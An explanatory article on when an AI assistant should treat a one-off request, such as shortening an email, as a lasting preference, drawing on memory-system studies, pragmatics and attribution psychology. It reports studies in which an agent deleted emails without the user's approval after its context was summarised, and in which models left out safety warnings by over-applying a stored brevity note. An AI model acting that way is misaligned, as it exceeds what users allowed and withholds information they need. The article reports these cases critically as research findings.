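# When an AI assistant should treat a one-off request as a lasting preference

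## What does an assistant have to decide when it receives a request?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude carry out people's requests, and many keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. When an assistant receives a request, it has to work out what the user wants now. It also has to judge how long the request applies, because a wish expressed once may hold for a single task or for years.

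Suppose that on a Monday a user pastes in a draft email to their manager, 240 words long, and writes "Cut this to 100 words." The user may want nothing more than a shorter version of this one email. But perhaps the manager never reads past the first paragraph, and every email to that manager should be short. The user may like all emails short, or all writing. Or the user cares about not wasting other people's time, and on Monday a short email happened to be the way to act on that. The readings call for different behaviour the following week:

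| What the user meant | Another email to the manager | An email to an old friend | A project report |
|---|---|---|---|
| This email only | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| All emails to this manager | About 100 words | No limit | No limit |
| All emails | About 100 words | About 100 words | No limit |
| All writing | About 100 words | About 100 words | As short as possible |
| Other people's time matters | Short, unless a longer email saves a round of questions | As long as the friend would enjoy | Full length, with a summary on top |

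Monday's 100-word email fits every reading in the table. Even if the user is delighted with it, the assistant can't tell which reading is right, because the readings don't call for different results until the next draft.

An instruction is what the user tells the assistant to do, such as cutting an email to 100 words. Its scope is the tasks, situations and period of time the user means it to cover. A local instruction is one the user means only for the present task or conversation. A standing preference is something the user wants across tasks until they change their mind. A standing rule is a standing preference written as an order to the assistant, such as "keep emails to my manager under 100 words".

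Scopes do not always widen in neat steps as they do in the table. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants concise work emails and more detailed personal ones, which fits none of the rows. A single sentence can also contain two instructions with different scopes. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who asks the assistant to email Sarah that the user is running late and, "from now on", to show them every draft before sending it. The first instruction ends when the email is sent, but the second also applies to later emails, until the user revises or revokes it or its scope runs out.

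A standing preference makes a practical difference only where it departs from what the assistant would have done anyway. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies this criterion in its test of 284 standing rules for 20 invented users, keeping a rule only if a helpful assistant that did not know it would plausibly act otherwise. In the paper's example, a user avoids crowded or loud events. An assistant that does not know this accepts an invitation to a crowded event on the user's behalf, without making any mistake in carrying out the task.

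Values, in the last row of the table, differ in kind from preferences. A value is what a person holds to be important and would give as a reason for many different preferences. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is among the most widely used, draws a similar distinction in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), where values are goals that apply across situations and guide a person's choices, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or objects. A value can recommend the opposite of the request that expressed it. Someone who asks for a short email to save the manager's time will want 300 words when 100 would lead to four follow-up questions. It is doubtful that an assistant can infer values from requests at all, since one action may serve several values.

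### The text a model has in front of it

A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines the window as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. The window begins with the system prompt, which the company or an app developer adds before the user types anything and which the user usually does not see. The conversation follows. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, ChatGPT shortens a conversation that outgrows the window, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain available to the model.

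A new conversation starts without the text of earlier ones. For a request to affect a later conversation, software has to save some text about it and give that text to the model again. Memory here means this saved text about a user, and products differ in what they save.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, write the process down as two functions and a model. From the history of interactions H, a writing step W produces the memory:

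M = W(H)

When a new query q comes in, a retrieval step R picks out stored items, and the model π generates its answer y from the query and those items:

r = R(M, q), y ~ π(· | q, r)

The last expression does not include the history H. Unless W saved the whole conversation, the model answers without the user's original wording or any hint it gave of how broadly the user meant the request to apply. Many deployed assistants also do little selection at the retrieval step. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that they often insert the stored facts and preferences as one flat list, whether or not they are relevant to the query.

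### Interpreting, writing and applying

An assistant with memory judges how broadly a request applies when it interprets the request, when it saves something about the request to memory, and when it applies a saved item to a later request.

The familiar decision is how to interpret the request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments in it. The document also says the model should attend to the goal behind a request and to background standards the user wouldn't think to mention. When shortening the email, the assistant should therefore keep the deadline and the polite tone.

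The user may paste in a second draft ten minutes later without giving a length, so the assistant has to decide whether the earlier length still applies. OpenAI's general rule is that when it is hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using the time between messages as one of the cues.

When the assistant decides whether to write a request to memory, it may well be sensible to lean the other way, against storing the request. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) start from the principle that a temporary request should not become a standing preference. Under their rules, the assistant takes a weaker action whenever the case for storing something is no better than the case for that action, because a wrong lasting entry can distort later behaviour, whereas the user at least sees an unnecessary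 question. They assume how harmful each mistake is and do not measure it, but the assumption is plausible. A user can object ten minutes into a conversation, but a week later nobody may connect a clipped email with a note from last Monday. Tan and colleagues took a similar view when they collected preferences from real chats. They excluded conversations that consisted mostly of rewriting, translation, proofreading or summarising, because these usually express temporary requirements. "Shorten" is on their list of trigger words, so a long draft with Monday's request attached is the sort of material they were trying to exclude.

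Models tend to record traits that users mention while asking for help with something else. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models help with an everyday matter, such as a dinner menu or a parking form, while the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote their own notes about the user, and between 78% and 100% of the notes, depending on the model, recorded the trait. In one note, the model also prescribed gentle, reassuring language, without tying this to numbers or forms. The user had spoken in general terms, which partly explains the breadth of the note, but the model added the instruction about tone itself.

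An assistant can misapply a note even when it was right to store it. In one of the real conversations in Tan and colleagues' collection, a user calls the guitarist Pat Metheny a genius. The researchers asked a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to name one musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With each of four memory systems, it named Metheny ten times out of ten, and with a fifth it did so nine times. When the model had the entire chat history in its context window instead, it named four different musicians over ten tries, none of them Metheny. This is a single case, but it suggests that a model gives a fact more weight when a memory system has singled it out than when the fact appears among dozens of conversations.

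The effect of a mistake, and who can correct it, depends on the step where it happens. If the assistant misreads Monday's request, the user sees a bad email and sends it back. If the assistant saves a bad note, such as "prefers emails of about 100 words", the user doesn't see the mistake at the time, and the note keeps affecting later emails. By next week the assistant can't tell that the user was talking about one email, because the sentence that showed this is no longer in its context window. If the assistant misapplies a sound note, it spoils one answer, but the note is unchanged and the assistant can apply it better next time.

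*MemTrace* (2026) classifies failures of memory systems similarly. Information may never be stored, a later update may damage it, or the system may delete it. Stored information may also fail to reach the model, or reach it and still not prevent a wrong answer. These are all ways of losing information, so a note that has come to apply too broadly fits among them only if its missing limit counts as lost information.

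Some evidence suggests that errors about a user's preferences are especially persistent. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) followed planted errors through later rounds of conversation and found that errors about preferences persisted mainly because the memory retained them. They outlasted every other type of error in one of the two small models tested, but errors about plans lasted longer in the other. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant stored preferences interfere with a model's understanding of what the user is asking for now, so the decision to store a preference can affect how an assistant interprets later requests.

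### Over-generalising and under-generalising

An assistant over-generalises when it treats a local instruction as lasting, or applies a lasting preference where it does not fit. It under-generalises when it treats a lasting preference as local, so the user has to repeat it.

Cahyono's main experiment gives an everyday example of over-generalising. It uses questions where a short answer can do harm. For example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs to hear about carbon monoxide. When the memory contained one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, all five models left out critical information more often. The share of such answers rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. A short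 answer can still include a warning, since Gemini's 23-word answer to the generator question included the one about distance from the house. The user may really have wanted short answers, but that preference did not extend to leaving out warnings.

Wang and colleagues give an example of under-generalising. They asked an agent (a model that can act through software tools) to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session grew long, the software condensed its history into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's condition. When the researchers repeated the condition straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Forgetting the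 condition therefore explained most of the failures, but some happened even when the agent had the instruction in front of it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and also found that systems that could state a preference correctly often failed to act on it.

Under-generalising a request about email length is less harmful than over-generalising it, because the user notices the mistake and can repeat the request. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the mistake results in deleted mail.

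A blanket rule prevents one of the errors but causes the other, and the benchmark of Li and colleagues shows how often. It has 70 test items, each with a remark, a possible memory entry and a later situation. Independent annotators decided that 18 entries should be stored as lasting preferences ("I always prefer dark mode") and that 22 applied only to the occasion ("Use APA for this report"). The remaining 30 called for checking a fact or asking the user. An assistant that stores everything gets the 18 right and the other 52 wrong, while one that treats everything as local gets 22 right and loses every lasting preference.

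The same model can store too much in one set-up and miss lasting preferences in another. When the small open model Qwen3.5-9B chose among four labels, it wrongly stored 17 items and missed no lasting preferences. When it had to choose a software tool instead, it wrongly stored 4 items and missed 15 of the 18 lasting preferences. The prompts were also worded differently, so the tools may not be the cause. There is a similar trade-off in training. Stephan and colleagues compared ways of teaching a model a piece of feedback. With the existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it didn't apply.

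Reducing one error does not have to increase the other, however. Given five written rules for judging each case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly stored one of the 70 items and missed two of the 18 it should have stored. The items are more predictable than real requests, since knowing only which of seven scenario types an item belonged to would have been enough to reach 80% accuracy, compared with Haiku's 86%. Even so, a fixed list of keywords about time and scope got only 18 of the 70 right, the same number as storing everything would have. Li and colleagues had included items in which words like "always" and "today" point to the wrong action.

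## How do people show whether a request is meant to last?

Keyword lists are poor at distinguishing lasting preferences from one-off instructions because the same word can be used in different ways. In "you always make these too long, cut it to 100 words", the word "always" is part of a complaint about the past, and the request applies to one draft. In "I realised today that I can't stand long emails", "today" refers to when the writer noticed the dislike, which may be years old. People rarely misunderstand such sentences. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means by their words in a particular situation.

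The central idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975), which holds that conversation rests on a cooperative principle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this as the assumption that the people we talk to are trying to communicate sensibly. Of the principle's several maxims, the one that matters most for scope is the maxim of quantity, which says that a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners who expect this can draw conclusions, which Grice called implicatures, from what a speaker leaves out. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), you ask Betsy how your friend Alex performed at a talent show, and she replies "Alex sang a song." Her answer is true but leaves out what you asked about, so the expected interpretation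 is that the performance was dull.

The maxim can suggest either that a request is meant to last or that it applies only once. Suppose a user pastes in an email and writes "Cut this to 100 words." If they wanted every email to be that short, the assistant would need to know, and a cooperative user would have added "and do the same with the others". Leaving this out suggests that the request applies only to this email. But a user who wanted only this email short could have added "just this one", and they didn't do that either. The assistant's interpretation depends on which addition it thinks the user would have bothered to make.

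### Cues in the wording

People can say outright how long a request should last, using "from now on", "going forward" or "whenever" for lasting requests and "for now" or "just this once" for temporary ones. But these phrases specify only part of the scope. In "From now on, keep it short", the period is clear, but "it" could mean emails to the manager or everything the assistant writes. "Just this once, skip the confirmation" implies that the user normally wants a confirmation and will want one again next time, so an assistant can learn of a lasting preference from a request for an exception.

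The form of a sentence can also show whether a request is meant to last. Linguists distinguish sentences about a particular episode from generic sentences, which are about a kind of thing, and habitual sentences, which are about what someone regularly does. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that generic sentences express lasting properties and habits, not passing events. "Birds fly" is about birds in general, but "birds are outside my tent" is about particular birds. "Long emails annoy him" and "this email is too long" differ in the same way, and only the first is relevant to next week's emails. However, grammar alone won't identify a generalisation. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, note that "a dog has four legs" is about all dogs despite the singular, whereas "dogs are on my front lawn" is about a few dogs despite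 the plural.

A stated reason is often more useful than a phrase about time, because the listener can work out from it what has to stay true for the request to keep making sense. If a user says "cut this to 100 words, my manager reads everything on his phone", the manager will still have the phone next week, and the listener also knows that the request is about emails to him. If the user says "cut this to 100 words, the form won't take more", the limit stops mattering once the user submits the form. Reasons can also mislead. "I'm in a rush" sounds temporary, but it may be true of the user every morning.

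A correction usually applies more broadly than a first request. A user who asks for a short email at the outset is describing what they want from that task, but one who objects to a long email is also telling the assistant that its usual way of writing doesn't suit them. Unless something changes, the assistant will write that way again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bother Me Again?* that users show most of their preferences about how an assistant should deal with people by reacting to what it does. They seldom say how much explanation they want or when the assistant may act without asking. Instead, they correct it or let a shortcut pass. Some corrections are less informative because they only repeat the original instruction, such as "no, 100 words" after a 140-word attempt.

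Users tend to change their wording when they repeat a correction. "Again", "still", "as usual" and "I've told you" all imply an earlier occasion, and a user who says them is treating the request as already in force. The simulated users in the same study also change how they respond, and one who has corrected a mistake twice may be more urgent the third time. Repetition without such words is harder to interpret. Three shortened emails could reflect three separate wishes, and whether they show a lasting preference is a statistical question.

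### Verb aspect in Russian and its neighbours

English uses the same verb form in "call me when you land" and "call me more often", but Russian speakers have to choose between two. Most Russian verbs have an imperfective form, for processes and repeated actions, and a perfective form, for an action seen as a completed whole. *4.2 Aspectual Usage in Imperatives* (Dickey, Saifeeva and Karpusheva, 2023), a chapter of a textbook for learners, gives the basic rule for orders and requests. A general instruction to do something repeatedly takes the imperfective, and a new request for one particular action takes the perfective. One of the chapter's imperfective examples is a plea to a sister, "zvoni mne pochashche" ("call me more often"). *Verbal Aspect in the Czech and Russian Imperative* gives a perfective example, "Otkroj dver', požalujsta!" ("please open the door!").

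This tendency has many exceptions. The imperfective also tells someone to start or continue an activity, as when a speaker hands over some paper and says "pishite" ("write"). It can even refer to a single action that the listener will finish, particularly when the speaker assumes the listener has already decided to do it. Conversely, the textbook's chapter *4.1 Imperfective Imperatives Can Refer to Single Completable Actions* mentions that writers of step-by-step instructions for the general public occasionally use perfectives for steps that many readers will carry out many times. Czech allows the perfective for repeated actions more freely than Russian does.

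Speakers also don't seem to rely on the verb alone. The comparison of Czech and Russian illustrates open-ended repetition with a Polish sentence meaning "always buy from me" and a Czech one meaning "always open the freezer for a short time only". Both use an imperfective verb, but both also include a word for "always". Aspect is therefore modest evidence about scope, and it is easily lost when an assistant takes notes in English, which has no verb form to record it.

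### An order as an item on a to-do list

A statement adds to what the speaker and listener jointly take to be true. An order such as "shut the window" is neither true nor false, so it must do something else. According to the linguist Paul Portner, it adds an item to the listener's to-do list, which limits what the listener can reasonably go on to do. Charlow discusses this account and its difficulties in *Restricting and embedding imperatives*.

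We can think of an assistant as adding each request to a to-do list, but that leaves open how long the item should stay there. The assistant can cross off "shut the window" once somebody has shut it. No single email completes "keep emails to my manager short", so that item has to stay until the user withdraws it or changes jobs. "Keep it short" could be either kind, so the assistant has to rely on something other than the request itself to decide when to remove it.

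Charlow mainly argues that Portner's account handles conditional orders, such as "If the temperature drops, shut the window!", less well than plain ones. A listener who adds only "shut the window" to the to-do list may shut it when the temperature hasn't dropped, so the condition has to go on the list with the action. Most standing preferences have this conditional form, such as "If the email is to my manager, keep it under 100 words." But the condition doesn't show how long the request lasts. The speaker may want the window shut only the next time the temperature drops, or every time it drops until spring.

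### What silence about duration is worth

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's reasoning into a calculation, the rational speech act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out one object and may use a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If the speaker says "blue", the word literally fits two objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so a thoughtful listener leans towards the blue square. Frank and Goodman tested the parts of this reasoning separately. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes separate questions about which word a speaker would choose, which object people expected beforehand, and how they interpreted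 a word.

The model has three layers. Write s for what the speaker means and u for the words the speaker uses. A literal listener L₀ considers only whether the words are true of each possible meaning, so that ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't:

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s)

A speaker S chooses words that would lead this literal listener to the right meaning, and sets that benefit against the cost c(u) of producing them:

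S(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(s | u) − c(u)])

The number α is the speaker's rationality. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains, the higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best available words. Finally, a pragmatic listener L₁ works backwards from the words to the meaning, using the prior probability P(s) of each meaning:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S(u | s) · P(s)

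The same model, with α set to 1, can describe a user who writes "keep it short". The user means either "this once" or "lasting", and the assistant considers the two equally likely before reading the request. The user could also have written "always keep it short", which is true only if the wish is lasting. At first, we assume that adding "always" takes no extra effort.

The literal listener gives each meaning a probability of 0.5 for the bare request, and gives "lasting" a probability of 1 for the longer request with "always". A user with a lasting wish chooses between the two phrasings with weights of 0.5 and 1, and so writes the bare request one time in three. A user with a wish for this occasion can only write the bare request. When the assistant receives the bare request, the absence of "always" therefore lowers the probability that the wish is lasting from 0.5 to (1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 ×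 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the alternative phrases. If the longer phrase carries a penalty of ln 2, its weight drops from 1 to 0.5, and a user with a lasting wish now writes the bare request half the time. If the user could also have written "just this once", people with a passing wish have a better phrase available too, so the bare request no longer suggests a passing wish in particular.

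| Phrases the user could have added | Bare request if the wish is lasting | Bare request if it is for this once | Probability of a lasting wish after the bare request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Always", at no cost | 1/3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Always", at a cost of ln 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Always" and "just this once", both at no cost | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| "Always" at a cost of ln 2, "just this once" at no cost | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 |

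In the last row, the same three words are mild evidence that the user wants something lasting. What the assistant can infer from silence about scope depends on what else the user would have said. The first row may be the most realistic for many people. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant keeps notes has no reason to add "always", so the assistant can't infer anything from its absence.

The other settings also matter. With α at 4 and an "always" that takes no extra effort to say, a bare request lowers the probability of a lasting wish to less than 0.06, because a speaker that careful would almost never leave the word out if they wanted the request to last. Prior expectations can outweigh the missing "always". If the assistant already has good grounds to put the probability at 0.8, the bare request lowers it only to 0.57.

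A more basic difficulty is that the speaker in the model has a definite meaning to convey, while a user trying to send one email before lunch may have no view about next week's emails. People generally mark only the distinctions that the situation calls for. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, observe that English speakers have words for maples and firs but rarely name each tree in the garden, since they seldom need to tell one from another. In their experiments with invented words, the vocabulary that pairs of people settled on also came to reflect the distinctions that mattered for their task. For a user working on one draft, the distinction between this email and all emails may not come up. The calculation shows which way a missing word should shift the interpretation of a listener who has reason to expect it. The actual probabilities would have to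 come from data on how users phrase things.

### What people carry over to the next conversation

People treat some things as settled for the future without anyone saying "from now on". The clearest evidence comes from how people name things. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) had pairs of people discuss the same pictures repeatedly. Different pairs had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same everyday object, but the two people within a pair soon used the same one. When the pictures included several shoes, speakers had to say something like "loafer" to identify the right one. They often kept saying "loafer" after the other shoes were gone, even though "shoe" would have been enough. They were more willing to drop the term with a new partner.

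Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between particular people about how to think of an object. Here a local choice became a lasting one, because people kept using the word after the need that produced it had passed. They also found that people hedged more in early rounds, with expressions such as "sort of", than in later ones. Hawkins and colleagues interpret a hedge as a sign that the speaker is not yet sure how the partner will understand the words. A request such as "Maybe a bit shorter?" seems to be a similar hedge, a proposal that the user may revise after seeing the result.

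Hawkins and colleagues then tested what happens when people change partners. They put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played with the other three members in turn. For sixteen rounds with each partner, the players used a chat box to describe four abstract shapes so that the partner could pick out the right one. Descriptions became shorter over the rounds with one partner and longer again when a new partner arrived. But the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first description for the previous partner.

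The players seem to have treated a label as specific to one partner at first, and to have trusted it more widely after it had worked with others. If they had applied everything they had learned to everyone, their labels would have stayed short when they changed partners, and if they had kept each partner completely separate, their labels would have started at the same length each time. Practice could explain some of the shortening, as the researchers acknowledge. Their best evidence that it does not explain all of it is that members of a group came to use similar labels, while different groups arrived at different ones.

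An assistant could follow the same policy with Monday's email. It would apply the 100-word limit only to emails to this manager until the user asked for short emails to other people too. The analogy is limited because the players were naming shapes, not giving instructions. The players also found out at once that a label was wrong, because the partner picked the wrong shape, but an assistant that applies a limit too widely may get no such signal.

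### What listeners take from a general statement

Sometimes the user does generalise, as in "I like short emails", "I don't eat meat" or "I work late", but it can still be unclear how broadly the statement applies. Tessler and Goodman studied habitual sentences by telling 150 people how often somebody had done something and asking whether they agreed with the general description. For example, if Bill smoked three times in the past month, would they agree that "Bill smokes"?

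No fixed number of occasions was enough for people to agree that someone habitually does something. People could strongly agree that someone writes novels after three times in five years, while some would not agree that someone drinks coffee after three times in a month. When told that someone had been to the cinema three times in a year, 81% agreed that the person goes to the movies, but only 45% agreed that someone who had played the banjo three times in two years plays the banjo. Across 93 combinations of action and frequency, frequency alone accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers. A model that also included how often people usually do each thing accounted for 89%.

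In that model, a general statement is true if the share of cases it fits, p, exceeds some threshold θ, but neither the words nor the grammar fix the threshold. The listener considers every threshold and weighs each by how plausible it is:

L(p, θ | u) ∝ P(θ) · P(p) if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an assistant doesn't know what share of emails a user wants short, so it treats every value of p and of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The user then says, "I like my emails short." A given p exceeds the threshold θ with probability p, so the assistant's new probability for each share is proportional to the share itself. On average, it should now expect the user to want about two thirds of emails short, with a one in four chance that the true share is below half. So the remark is good evidence of a standing preference, but poor grounds for a rule without exceptions. Better knowledge of what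 people usually want would change these figures, as it did with novels and coffee.

In a further experiment, Tessler and Goodman tested whether a habitual sentence reports the past or predicts the future. They gave 150 people the same kind of history, sometimes with a piece of news. People tended to agree that John smokes when he had smoked three times in the past month, but not when he had also quit yesterday. Over the 21 actions, agreement fell from 85% to 29% after news of this sort, and rose to 90% after news that made the action more likely. Another 120 people estimated how often each person would do the action in future. The model explained 93% of the variation in agreement using these forecasts, and 3% using the past frequencies.

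So a person who says "I keep my emails to Dana short" is making a prediction about future emails. The result also helps explain why reasons are such good cues. John's history is identical in both versions of the story, and people change their minds because they learn something about its cause. However, the experiments used statements about other people's behaviour. A request expresses what someone wants, and a person may sincerely say "I like short emails" while sending long ones all week.

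### Whether language models pick up the same cues

No published test seems to compare people's and current models' judgments of how long the same requests apply, with and without phrases like "just this once". Related tests provide partial evidence.

Larger models come closer to people in interpreting implicature in general. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with a human baseline and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often matched human interpretations well, while smaller models did worse and were uneven across types of message. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models perform well below humans on pragmatic tasks overall, but it relies on measurements from 2024. Neither result is strong evidence about the best models of late 2026, which have very probably improved on both.

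Remembering a time frame that nobody repeats is closer to the problem of scope. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions that set a time period and follow-ups that left it implicit. In one example, the conversation was about 2010, but the model answered the follow-up with policies from later years. Even the leading models tested often made this kind of mistake. The questions were factual, but a model needs the same ability when a user writes "for this week's emails, keep it short" and then pastes in three drafts.

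Models may also make less use of a shared history than people do. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a shape-naming game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. Late in a session, the humans used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. Human partners developed private labels such as "the batman", but the agents kept giving full descriptions, averaging 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn against 7 for the humans.

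To find out whether shared vocabulary came from shared history, the researchers also compared rounds from pairs that had never met each other. The overlap in wording almost disappeared for humans but stayed at about 98% for the agents, the same as between real partners. The agents were evidently using a common stock of phrases rather than ones they had worked out together. There was no penalty for long messages, which may explain their length but not why strangers' wording overlapped as much as partners' did. However, the study measured how GPT-5 talks, and a model can understand a private label without coining one.

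The most direct evidence comes from a study by Li, Chen and colleagues, in which simulated users never state their preferences. An assistant has to infer them from the users' reactions over 99 sessions covering four months of work and private life. Two annotators who checked a sample agreed that the reactions conveyed the intended preference in 99.3% of cases, so the cues were clear enough for people. Yet memory systems that search stored text for relevant passages chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it applied preferences outside the part of life they belonged to. This error matters because in 18 of 56 cases a user wanted one thing at work and another at home. Comparing the assistants with the annotators is somewhat unfair, since the annotators only had to judge reactions placed in front of them,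 while the assistants had to find the relevant ones months later.

Some developers have a model judge duration as a separate step. *Rhea* (2025) prompts a model to decide whether a message is a "global instruction" that affects all later replies, such as "All future answers must be less than 30 words." That example is about as explicit as a request can be, and a yes-or-no answer can't represent a preference that covers only emails to one person. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a memory system in which a model estimates how long each item will stay useful. If the model doesn't give a usable answer, the system falls back on keywords. Words like "today" and "right now" give an item two hours, "meeting" or "project" gives it a day, and an item without any of the listed words gets about 45 days. Under this fallback rule, "from now on, decline every meeting before ten" would count as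 useful for a day, and "keep it short" for about 45 days.

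## How much does one request reveal about what someone wants in general?

A request is some evidence of a general preference, even when its wording doesn't make clear how broadly it applies. Someone who asks for a shorter email is more likely to prefer short emails in general than someone who doesn't ask. How much more likely depends on what else could have led to the request. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in how people judge each other, since people often draw conclusions about someone's character from a single act.

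### What people conclude from a single act

In 1965 the psychologists Ned Jones and Keith Davis published the first systematic model of how observers infer a lasting trait from an act. In a correspondent inference, the observer credits a person with a trait that matches the act, such as generosity after a donation. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, describes the theory as a standard for which acts justify a conclusion the observer would not have assumed anyway. By that standard, an assistant learns almost nothing about the user from a request to correct the spelling of the manager's name, because nearly everyone would want that, but it learns more from a request to remove every adjective.

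Two years later Harold Kelley proposed that people explain an act by comparing it with other cases. If John laughs at a comedian, we can ask whether he always laughs at this comedian (consistency), whether he laughs only at this one (distinctiveness), and whether everybody else laughs too (consensus). The same comparisons work for a user who shortens an email to their manager:

| Kelley's test | The cause is probably the user | The cause is probably the manager |
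|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the user shorten every email to this manager? | Yes | Yes |
| Distinctiveness: does the user shorten only this manager's emails? | No | Yes |
| Consensus: do other people shorten their emails to this manager? | No | Yes |

If the user doesn't usually shorten emails to the manager, the cause was probably something about the occasion, such as a rambling draft.

McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's proposal by giving 64 students short descriptions of 16 events, each with one of the eight possible combinations of information about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. All three kinds of information affected what the students named as the cause and how far they expected the behaviour to extend, for example whether the person described would laugh at a friend's joke. But McArthur supplied the information, and acknowledged that the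 method couldn't show whether people look for it on their own. An assistant that has seen one request from a new user has no information about consistency or distinctiveness, and at best some about consensus, from what other users ask for.

People often draw conclusions without these comparisons. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) reviews three decades of research on the tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. In the classic experiment, by Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some were told that the writer had chosen the position, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Students who were told it was assigned still thought the writer partly believed it, though they inferred much less from the essay than those who were told it was chosen.

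*The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* reports a replication in which readers rated the writers of essays for and against affirmative action. Ratings of the two groups differed by 2.0 standard deviations when the writers had chosen their position, and still differed by 0.84 when they had not. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it recorded "likes brevity" about a user who was filling in a form with a 100-word limit.

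Later work suggests that the readers were less unreasonable than they seemed. In *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) point out that readers should ignore an assigned essay when judging the writer's views only if the writer had no choice. In a 1980 study, fewer than 70% of students complied when a researcher told them to write in support of a controversial university policy. If strong opponents sometimes refuse, an essay in favour is still some evidence of what its writer thinks. In Walker and colleagues' model, readers should disregard the essay almost completely only when more than about 98% of people would comply. The model reproduces the pattern of the classic results, but the researchers chose plausible settings for it rather than trying to match the exact ratings.

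Jennings found that readers' ratings of writers' beliefs fit the readers' own assumptions about how much pressure the writers were under. But Jennings also notes that such ratings tend to be closer to the position in the essay than to what the writers say they believe, so readers may be reasoning soundly from wrong assumptions. *Correspondence Bias*, a study that included investment decisions, found that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias in the people most prone to it. This is a reason for an assistant to record the circumstances of a request alongside the request itself.

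### The email example in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write L for a lasting wish for short emails and r for a request to shorten one. The rule needs a prior, P(L), which is the probability of a lasting wish before the request. It also needs the chance of the request with and without such a wish:

P(L | r) = P(r | L) · P(L) / [P(r | L) · P(L) + P(r | not L) · P(not L)]

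Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in five has a lasting preference for shorter emails, so the prior is 0.2. A user with this preference asks for a shorter version of any given email with probability 0.6, and a user without it does so with probability 0.1, because some drafts are too long. After one request, the probability that the user has the lasting preference is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which is 0.6.

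Several pieces of evidence are easier to follow using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each observation multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and every request multiplies them by six.

| What the assistant has seen | Chance of the latest event if the wish is lasting | Chance if it is not | Probability of a lasting wish |
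|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.2 |
| One request | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A second request, on another email | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One request, then a long draft accepted without complaint | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

One request triples the probability that the person wants the same thing in general, but an assistant that always treated it as a lasting preference would still be wrong four times in ten. A second request raises the probability substantially, as long as it concerns a different email and doesn't just correct a failed first attempt.

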